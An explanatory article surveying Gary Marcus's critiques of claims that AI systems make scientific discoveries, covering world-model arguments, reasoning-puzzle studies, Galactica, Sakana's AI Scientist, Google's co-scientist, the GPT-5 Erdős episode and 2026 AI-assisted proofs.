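# Gary Marcus's critiques of claims that AI makes scientific discoveries

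## Why Marcus says language models lack what science needs

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. He began by studying how children learn the past tense of English, comparing them with the neural networks of the time, and argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that human thought relies on abstract rules which those networks could not learn. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis applied this argument to modern AI in *Rebooting AI* (2019), and he continues to make it in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*. Much of the newsletter disputes announcements that an AI system has done original science. One was the October 2025 claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

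Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Marcus grants that they are useful for coding, brainstorming and writing. But he argues that scientists need an explicit model of what they are studying and the ability to reason from it over many steps without error, and that LLMs lack both.

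### The argument

Marcus has made his case piecemeal over nearly thirty years. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that he wants AI to combine "the causal reasoning abilities of our best scientists" with the raw power of computers. Causal reasoning requires what he calls a world model, an internal representation of the things in a situation, their properties and how they change, which a system can update and reason from. He explains this most fully in a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. Its examples of world models include a database of names and addresses, the physics engine of a video game, and the running record a foraging ant keeps of its position, which lets it walk straight home. Some researchers use the term for any function that predicts the next state from the current one, but Marcus doubts that such a function is enough.

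Marcus argues that LLMs do not build such models because of how neural networks learn. His argument goes back to a 1998 experiment, which he described to Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. He trained small networks to copy their input to their output, using only even numbers written in binary. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. The networks copied new even numbers well but failed systematically on odd ones. They had approximated the function over the examples without learning the rule "output equals input". Marcus thinks today's LLMs share this defect, doing well near their training data but breaking down far from it. If he is right, this is a serious weakness for science, where a new result is by definition not in the data.

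The claim is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. Critics can easily label every success "near" the training data and every failure "far" from it after the fact.

Marcus also does not expect scaling, the building of ever larger models on ever more data, to fix this, because more examples still do not supply the rule. In a 2026 conversation, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he credited most of the recent progress to the harness, the software around a model that feeds it input, keeps its notes and runs tools for it. The harness, he said, "is really symbolic AI". A symbolic system is software that manipulates explicit symbols by fixed rules, such as a calculator, a programming language or a proof checker. One example is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check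 every step, which was used to check several of the AI-written proofs of 2026.

Marcus therefore proposes neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with symbolic components. His examples include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, and the chess engine Stockfish, in which a network evaluates positions while conventional code generates and searches the moves. People disagree about how much the two must be combined for a system to count as neurosymbolic, and much of the later dispute depends on the answer. Marcus told Hoffmann that hybrids might get part of the way to a system that could observe something and build a structured account of how it works, but that they would not be enough.

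### A queen jumps a knight

Marcus's favourite illustration is chess. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it said no and explained the rule correctly. But in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT jumped a queen over a knight.

Marcus explains that a system can produce standard opening moves from the statistics of recorded games. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, but by the middle of the game there are billions, and almost none of them appear in any record. A player then has to know where the pieces are. An ordinary chess program can rule out illegal moves because it stores the board and updates it after every move, but an LLM, he says, doesn't keep such a table. At Marcus's request, the French computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3, then a new OpenAI model, and forced it into illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

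A handful of games can show that a model is unreliable. It cannot show that the model has no board at all, since a distracted beginner also loses track of a board that he or she does represent. The failing did persist: in July 2026 jonathan, in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a short blog post about the benchmark ChessBench, still described illegal moves by leading models. (Claude wrote the post's summary, so it is thin support.)

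### Apple's puzzles

Better evidence for the claim about multi-step reasoning arrived in June 2025, from six researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, LLMs whose training leads them to write out long intermediate work before answering. They wanted tasks that they could make harder by degrees while the rules stayed fixed, and settled on four puzzles:

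- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger on a smaller. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk doubles the work.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
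- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary LLMs matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, it came at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a Hanoi puzzle that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, an explanation that matches Marcus's argument about training data. Close to the point of collapse, the models wrote less intermediate work, even though most of their allowance was unused. Even giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

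Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that LLMs could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people also fail at the eight-disk version, but argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, ought to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but it changes the standard from whether a system can reason to whether it is as dependable as a calculator, which no scientist is unaided.

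The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely drafted, came within days. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, so the Apple team had wrongly marked models down for failing to solve those cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version, in which performance still collapses at three pairs.

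Lawsen also blamed limits on output length, but Apple has the stronger case here. Lawsen's own calculations show that at about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and the models were failing at eight. Lawsen's other explanation was that the models cut long lists short even when they had room to finish. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting a list short would not explain an illegal move.

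Marcus reported that Claude scored a little under 80% on the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks and almost zero with eight. That drop is much steeper than a constant rate of small errors would predict. Seven disks take 127 moves, so solving them 80% of the time implies about 99.8% accuracy per move. The same accuracy would give a score of roughly 64% with eight disks.

Lawsen's remaining point matters more for science. When asked for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, four leading models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That objection is fair, but a scientist with a thousand tedious steps to carry out would also write a program.

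Newer systems have moved the collapse a long way. In September 2025 *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could execute in one turn: Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Two months later Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate call of an LLM, threw out malformed answers and sampled until one answer led its rivals by *k* votes. If a single call is right with probability *p* and faces one rival answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

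1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the error rate is about one in a hundred million steps. Small, cheap models were enough. Marcus could fairly say the result supports his view, since ordinary code splits the task and counts the votes. But it also shows that an LLM's mistakes don't by themselves imply a limit on what people can build out of LLMs, and in science the output of the whole system is what matters.

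### Looking inside

Puzzle scores measure only a network's behaviour, so they don't settle whether it contains a world model. Marcus wrote in June 2025 that attempts to find such a model inside a network had met with "very limited success". The only solid result he had seen concerned the board game Othello.

In that work, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, without giving it a board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the position of every piece from the network's internal activity. Later probes did so with more than 99% accuracy, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the original nonlinear probes might have been powerful enough to compute the board themselves. Simple linear probes later succeeded as well, which mostly answers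 this concern. An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers flipped a piece on the network's internal board without changing the list of moves, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that one would expect this result if the network uses its internal board to choose moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports a similar intervention in networks that learned two sets of rules at once, where a probe for one game could steer the other about equally well.

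So a network trained only to predict can induce something close to what Marcus means by a world model. The evidence from chess is less clear. Adam Karvonen had reported an internal board in a chess-trained network in 2024, before Marcus wrote that he knew of none in harder games. But Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small chess networks and tested each against an opponent that played only legal moves, chosen to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 made illegal moves. One of them, trained on ten million random games, did so in 17% of games when it played both sides with its own preferred moves, and in 97% against this opponent. In most of the networks, the decoded board had no causal role in the next move.

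The closest thing to a test in science itself also supports Marcus. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. When the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets and fitted a formula to its predictions, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), looks for the cause in inductive biases, a network's built-in tendencies towards certain kinds of solution. Both studies, like the chess one, concern specialised networks that are very different from a commercial LLM.

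Evidence from general-purpose LLMs suggests that they often form an internal model and then fail to use it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put fruit names on the points of a grid, showed LLMs a random walk from point to point, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Earlier work had found that LLMs build an internal map of the grid but still get the answer wrong. When Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples from other grids, accuracy rose in nine LLMs. The map was no better than before, but erasing it now harmed the answers more, which suggests that the LLMs had begun to rely on it. A similar failure may explain the jumping queen, where the rule was plainly available but did not affect the move.

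This work contradicts Marcus's claim that LLMs never induce proper models of anything. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that LLMs form patchy models and use them unreliably.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

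Marcus took an interest in ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize that puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so that it must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Models from earlier in 2026 did very poorly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored under 1%. Their most common fault was one Marcus might have predicted, in that they identified that a button rotated an object but failed to infer what the rotation was for. Some of the weakness came from the test's bare harness, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued in July.

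Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that with the second harness, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote its notes in a compact algebra it devised, recording one planned sequence as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

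Marcus (2026) responded the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. After campaigning for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and manipulated them. He said the key unanswered question was how robust this ability is. He expected the system to struggle with open-ended tasks and do best in verifiable domains such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check a proposed answer. Like ARC Prize, he rejected Brockman's claim of AGI. He described the whole post as very tentative.

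Marcus has long held that AI needs symbolic world models to cope with novelty, and Astra's notes are decent evidence for that. He has also held that LLMs will not develop such models by themselves. In 2025 he wrote that people hope the models will simply "emerge" and that they don't. If Astra is an LLM that learned to write this notation in training, he was wrong about what LLMs can do. If OpenAI built in a separate symbolic component, he may have been right on both counts. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to tell, as Marcus has complained.

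Marcus could argue that a network writing algebra is already neurosymbolic, but that definition would also cover any LLM that does sums on a scratchpad, and it would make his claim that LLMs need symbolic help much weaker. The label fits better in a separate trial where Astra wrote and ran its own maze solvers and planners, though the model supplied the symbolic part there too. Astra had watched an unfamiliar game and built a structured account of how it worked, a task for which Marcus had told Hoffmann even hybrids would not be enough.

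His doubt about robustness is better supported. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most research. It is also unclear how much the notation contributes, because the near-perfect score came from the harness that preserves reasoning nobody outside OpenAI can read. Researchers could adapt the Othello experiment to test this, by changing one line of Astra's notes in the middle of a game and checking whether its next moves follow the altered line.

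## Disputed claims of automated research, 2022 to October 2025

Between November 2022 and October 2025, Meta, Sakana AI, Google and OpenAI each announced that an AI system could do, or had done, part of a scientist's work. Marcus attacked Meta's and OpenAI's claims within days. He said little about Google's and apparently wrote nothing in his newsletter about Sakana's, so the main objections to those two came from other people.

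### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, an LLM for science, on 15 November 2022. Its developers had trained it on 106 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers but also from computer code, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it as a successor to search engines, able to write literature reviews and perhaps find hidden connections between separate studies. It did well for its time, scoring 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a much larger Google model.

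Galactica produced references the same way it produced everything else, by predicting text. Taylor and colleagues put markers around the citations in the training data, so that the model learned to predict a likely citation for a given sentence. They chose not to connect it to a database where it could look papers up, though they acknowledged a strong case for doing so in future.

The weakness showed within hours. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus shared an article about bears in space that Galactica had made up, and called its output "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math". He said every other LLM he had seen also made things up. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he reported on Twitter that Galactica's encyclopedia entry about him was 85% wrong and warned of a "tipping point" in the spread of misinformation. Michael Black, a director at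 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also tested Galactica and got citations to papers that do not exist. He feared that such text would get into real submissions and that other scientists would copy the false references.

Meta took the public Galactica demo down after three days, though researchers could still get the models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it". He gave a fuller reply in the comments on *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He wrote that Galactica was a research project and that people should think of it as "a super predictive keyboard". He said its developers had taken the demo down themselves because the reaction upset them so much. He added that many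 critics had never tried it and that others had asked it for the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass, which he compared to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab each other.

The comparison to a keyboard works for the crushed glass example but less well for the invented references, since Galactica was partly meant to supply references. LeCun had also introduced it very differently, promising that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

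Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, was more willing to blame the launch. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she said the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big. She also said Galactica made things up less often than other models. ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica with the same flaw and had 100 million weekly users within a year, so the flaw can't be the whole reason Galactica failed. But it mattered more for Galactica because Meta had offered the model to researchers, who need real references.

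### Sakana's AI Scientist

Galactica wrote about science without doing any. In August 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced a system that was supposed to do all of it, at least in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described how it goes from an idea to a reviewed paper for less than $15:

1. A person supplies a template, the code for a small working experiment. An LLM proposes new directions, scores each for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas that are too close to published work.
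2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the experiment, with up to four more attempts if the code fails. It then plans the next experiment in light of the results, for up to five rounds.
3. The system writes up its notes and plots section by section as a conference paper, and searches for references to add.
4. Another LLM reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

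Lu and colleagues reported that this automated reviewer judged some of the papers good enough for a top conference. They tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment and 50% for random guessing. But it approved 31% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the comparable figure for the humans was 17%, so its approval is fairly weak evidence that a paper is good.

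Sakana's AI Scientist had lacked an independent test until Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. They gave the system a template from their own field, recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), along with two ideas, and had it generate ten more. It classed all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a familiar technique for training neural networks. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that did run was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout.

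The seven experiments that ran produced seven papers. Four of these contained wrong or invented numbers, and the median paper cited only five sources. Some had missing figures, repeated sections or leftover placeholder text ("Conclusions Here"). The automated reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven but missed their most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although human reviewers had accepted five of the ten. It was too harsh in this small sample, whereas it had been too lenient in Sakana's own larger test.

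Beel and colleagues used one dataset in one field, so their failure rates may not hold elsewhere. Despite those rates, they considered the system a significant leap. They compared its papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but each one cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human labour.

They had tested the first version. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the second, which needs no template. It writes its own code and improves it by tree search, which means trying several variants, keeping the best and branching again from there. Sakana then arranged a better test than its own reviewer could provide by submitting three of the system's papers, with the organizers' permission, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as hoped. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but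 not which ones.

One paper, on a training method that had failed to help, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. The other two papers fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed in advance, so *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) was an odd title for the announcement. The announcement was otherwise candid. In it, Sakana's researchers reported that they had reviewed the three papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference. They also pointed out an "embarrassing" error, in which the system credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong author.

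Workshops have a low standard for acceptance. This one accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, their account of the system in *Nature*. They also disclosed that people had picked the most promising outputs at every stage, but argued that this only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many others. That is true, and it means that the accepted paper was the system's own work. But judging which ideas are promising is a large part of a scientist's job, and here people did it. Without their help, the success rate would probably have been lower than one in three.

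The *Nature* paper lists naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, much as Beel and colleagues had found. The researchers expect better LLMs to fix many of these, and an updated version of their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models. They are less sure that such systems will ever make great conceptual leaps.

### Google's AI co-scientist

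*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's AI co-scientist in February 2025. The system only suggests hypotheses, and people run the experiments. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a group of LLM agents, each with its own task, propose hypotheses, debate and rank them, and send the best back for improvement. Early laboratory experiments supported some of the system's predictions about new uses for existing drugs and about antibiotic resistance, according to *Google’s co-scientist hopes to accelerate scientific discoveries*.

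Marcus's known comment on the co-scientist is a single, fairly kind sentence in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* (Marcus, 2025). He used the system as an example of "the best work" in the field, but observed that human scientists were still choosing the research goals. He was criticizing the prediction that AI would match Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027, and had no doubt that AI would be valuable to future laureates.

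Others were harsher about the drugs. Google had said the system found new ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Steven O'Reilly, who works at a British biotech company, replied that the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic", Futurism reported. The pathologist Favia Dubyk thought the leukaemia results were too vague for any scientist to take seriously.

The most famous case involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not published the answer. In 2024 he gave the problem to the co-scientist. Within two days it produced five possible explanations, ranked by priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. One was that the bacteria might be hijacking pieces of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. This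 was the team's own hypothesis, and they said having it at the start would have saved them years.

Citing *New Scientist*, the writer David Gerard objected that the system had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's own team that contained a version of the hypothesis. The BBC left this out of its report, according to ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), which quotes Gerard.

Both accounts can be true. The co-scientist could not have copied the final answer, which was unpublished, but it could have reached it by a short step from the 2023 paper. That would be much less impressive than doing a decade's work in two days. Penadés's team also had to show that the hypothesis was correct, which takes far longer than thinking of it. Penadés is a co-author of Google's paper, so his account is not independent. A fairer test would be to withhold the 2023 paper and ask the same question again.

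Google acknowledged that the co-scientist had drawn on decades of open research on the topic, and described it as an assistive technology. When *Nature* published a paper on the system in May 2026, Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) noted that the examples were all biological and that most of the hypotheses were simple, such as that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

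### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Erdős episode began with an accurate post on X by Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, on 11 or 12 October 2025 (accounts differ). He wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős problem 339 by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces what happened next. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed up with a longer list. GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems that were "listed as open", he wrote, and had made significant partial progress on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. In the course of three posts, a good literature search had turned into a mathematical breakthrough.

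Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that when he marks a problem as open, he means he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

In *Erdosgate*, Marcus blamed Bubeck. He wrote that Bubeck made "a HUGE claim" on a Friday, that 100,000 people saw it, and that Bubeck deleted it the next day and said people had misunderstood him. Marcus did not believe him. The press mostly quoted Weil instead, as did Olson (2025) in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. The Decoder's reporting gives Marcus's version some support. It said that other OpenAI researchers had echoed the claim and that Bubeck himself had used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". But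 it was Weil who called the ten problems "previously unsolved", and Marcus's post doesn't mention him.

Bubeck later wrote a long defence, which Marcus added to his post. He said he was excited because tools like GPT-5 could help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand" existing knowledge, not because AI was discovering results on its own. He called his joke about problem 339 "tongue-in-cheek", but accepted that the moment called for a more serious tone. His post about problem 339 supports his account, since it plainly described a literature search. It also means that he knew what GPT-5 had done when he chose the vaguer wording.

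The phrase "found a solution" can mean working out a proof or locating one in an old journal, and only the first is a discovery. A friend of Marcus's compared OpenAI's claim to telling your girlfriend that you had figured out a problem when you had just googled it. That is a fair criticism of Weil's post, but it slightly undervalues the search. Bloom, who keeps the list, didn't know about these papers. Searches like this are hard when the relevant work is scattered or uses different terms for the same thing, and a proof that specialists have lost track of is of little use to them. The mathematician Terence Tao saw this kind of tedious work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics, more than solving the hardest open problems.

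Some critics also overstated their case. Olson wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", but by Bloom's account it had supplied references rather than passing the work off as its own. People at OpenAI made the false claim of originality.

### Old results, poor work and misleading announcements

Critics in these disputes made three complaints, often at the same time: that a result was not new, that the work was poor, and that the company had misdescribed what its system did. Each complaint would take different evidence to answer, and only some are relevant to what LLMs can do.

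GPT-5 found ten old proofs, which is almost no evidence about whether it could have written a new one. Nobody had shown that it couldn't, and AI did solve open Erdős problems in 2026. The complaint that the results weren't new is stronger against the AI Scientist, which was supposed to check whether its ideas were new but accepted micro-batching as novel. The Penadés case is somewhere in between, and only a rerun without the 2023 paper would show how much of the answer was new.

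The complaint that the work is poor best fits Marcus's general argument that LLMs lack a reliable model of what they are writing about. He would expect Galactica's imaginary papers and the AI Scientist's invented numbers. But this kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. Beel and colleagues found a 42% failure rate in a system from 2024, which is weak evidence about a system built on the models of 2026.

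In *Erdosgate*, Marcus complains that people believed Weil's extraordinary claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems without checking it. He doesn't argue that GPT-5 was incapable of solving an open problem, and Weil's post would have been just as misleading if GPT-5 had proved a new theorem the next day. Marcus compares the episode to OpenAI's 2019 claim that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube, which he says the company refused to correct. He was right that people accepted the Erdős claim without checking it, even if he blamed the wrong person or only one of those responsible.

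Even an honest announcement of a correct new result might still not end the argument. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that it is not very hard to produce something new and true, for instance by chaining together a few known facts. It is harder to produce something that other researchers find interesting, and they disagree about what is interesting. The commentary suggests that pure mathematics might be the easiest place to start, because a computer can check a proof. A famous open problem also avoids some of the disagreement about interest, since mathematicians have already said they want the answer.

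## How Marcus responded when AI proved open problems

Between May and November 2026, AI systems went from disproving one well-known conjecture to proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus wrote about each of the main results within days. He accepted that they were impressive but disputed how much of the work the AI had done alone and whether the same methods would be useful outside mathematics.

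### From the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

The run-up to these proofs began in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis called the results "awfully impressive". They also pointed out that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, and thought it preposterous that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had brought up the moon landing.

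They complained mainly that neither company had explained why its system was so much better than earlier ones. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to expect the unknown techniques to work on other kinds of problem. They also doubted that contest skills would carry over to research. By their count, AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. They called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

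Ten months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and most people who worked on the problem agreed and tried to prove it. The model instead looked for a counterexample and found one. Thomas Bloom, who had rejected OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems the previous October, reviewed the output. He credited the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

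Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. But he noted that OpenAI had not said how many prompts it tried or how many failed, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator".

The next result concerned one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carries a million-dollar prize. The problem involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", developing a point where the equations break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. A dispute over credit began at once, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a rival proof. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that rumours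 of their method had reached OpenAI and that its researchers then finished the proof with a single prompt, but OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Marcus's post the next day, *Two dire warnings* (2026), dealt mainly with OpenAI's conduct and Terence Tao's fears for mathematics. Marcus quoted OpenAI's admission that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. He wrote that there was "fat chance" of AI curing cancer if nobody trusted the companies with their ideas.

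### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the total as 372 papers, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives it as 706 significant results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers to many optimization problems than a standard method gives.

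Marcus replied the next day, in haste before a flight, with *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). OpenAI had said that it used the "same procedure" for the results and an unreleased model. This, he wrote, "would never pass peer review", and he listed what was missing:

- **The procedure.** OpenAI had not explained what it was.
- **The architecture.** Nobody outside could tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean then checked it, or whether the two worked back and forth.
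- **The failure rate.** OpenAI had not said how often the system failed.
- **The training.** OpenAI had not described the training data or what it did to the model afterwards.

As a result, Marcus argued, outsiders had "zero idea" whether the method would generalize beyond mathematics. The system might be a legitimate step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) in a domain where answers can be verified, with no generality at all.

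Marcus was largely right about the secrecy, though OpenAI had said more about Navier–Stokes. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) recounts that groups of agents explored different versions of the problem, with roughly 10,000 agents in the group that succeeded. An intermediate result on the simpler Euler equations went back into the search, and OpenAI's Codex passed insights between groups. The agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution and another 17 to formalize and check it in Lean. This is a useful outline of one successful run, but it doesn't include a failure rate.

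A proof is correct however many attempts failed before it, so the missing failure rate doesn't weaken the claim that OpenAI's system can solve open problems. It matters much more for Marcus's question about other fields. A proof checker can reject a thousand bad proofs quickly, whereas a biologist might need months to rule out one bad hypothesis. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could therefore be very good at mathematics but nearly useless in a laboratory.

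### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in its most familiar form the claim that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*. OpenAI's October release had included a weaker version. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalization of it. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers.

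Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, names Marcus among the commentators who were surprised.

Marcus called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026), but thought people had widely misread it. He said that a talented mathematician had guided the AI, and that the proof relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which have no equivalent in a field like medicine. Nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof, and he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts. It reminded him of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which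 beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but didn't change the world the way many had predicted.

### How much Alpöge contributed

Alpöge's own statement largely supports Marcus's point about guidance. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He had seen two very different ideas work in a simpler "toy" setting, and he steered the work to the analogous setting for the real problem.

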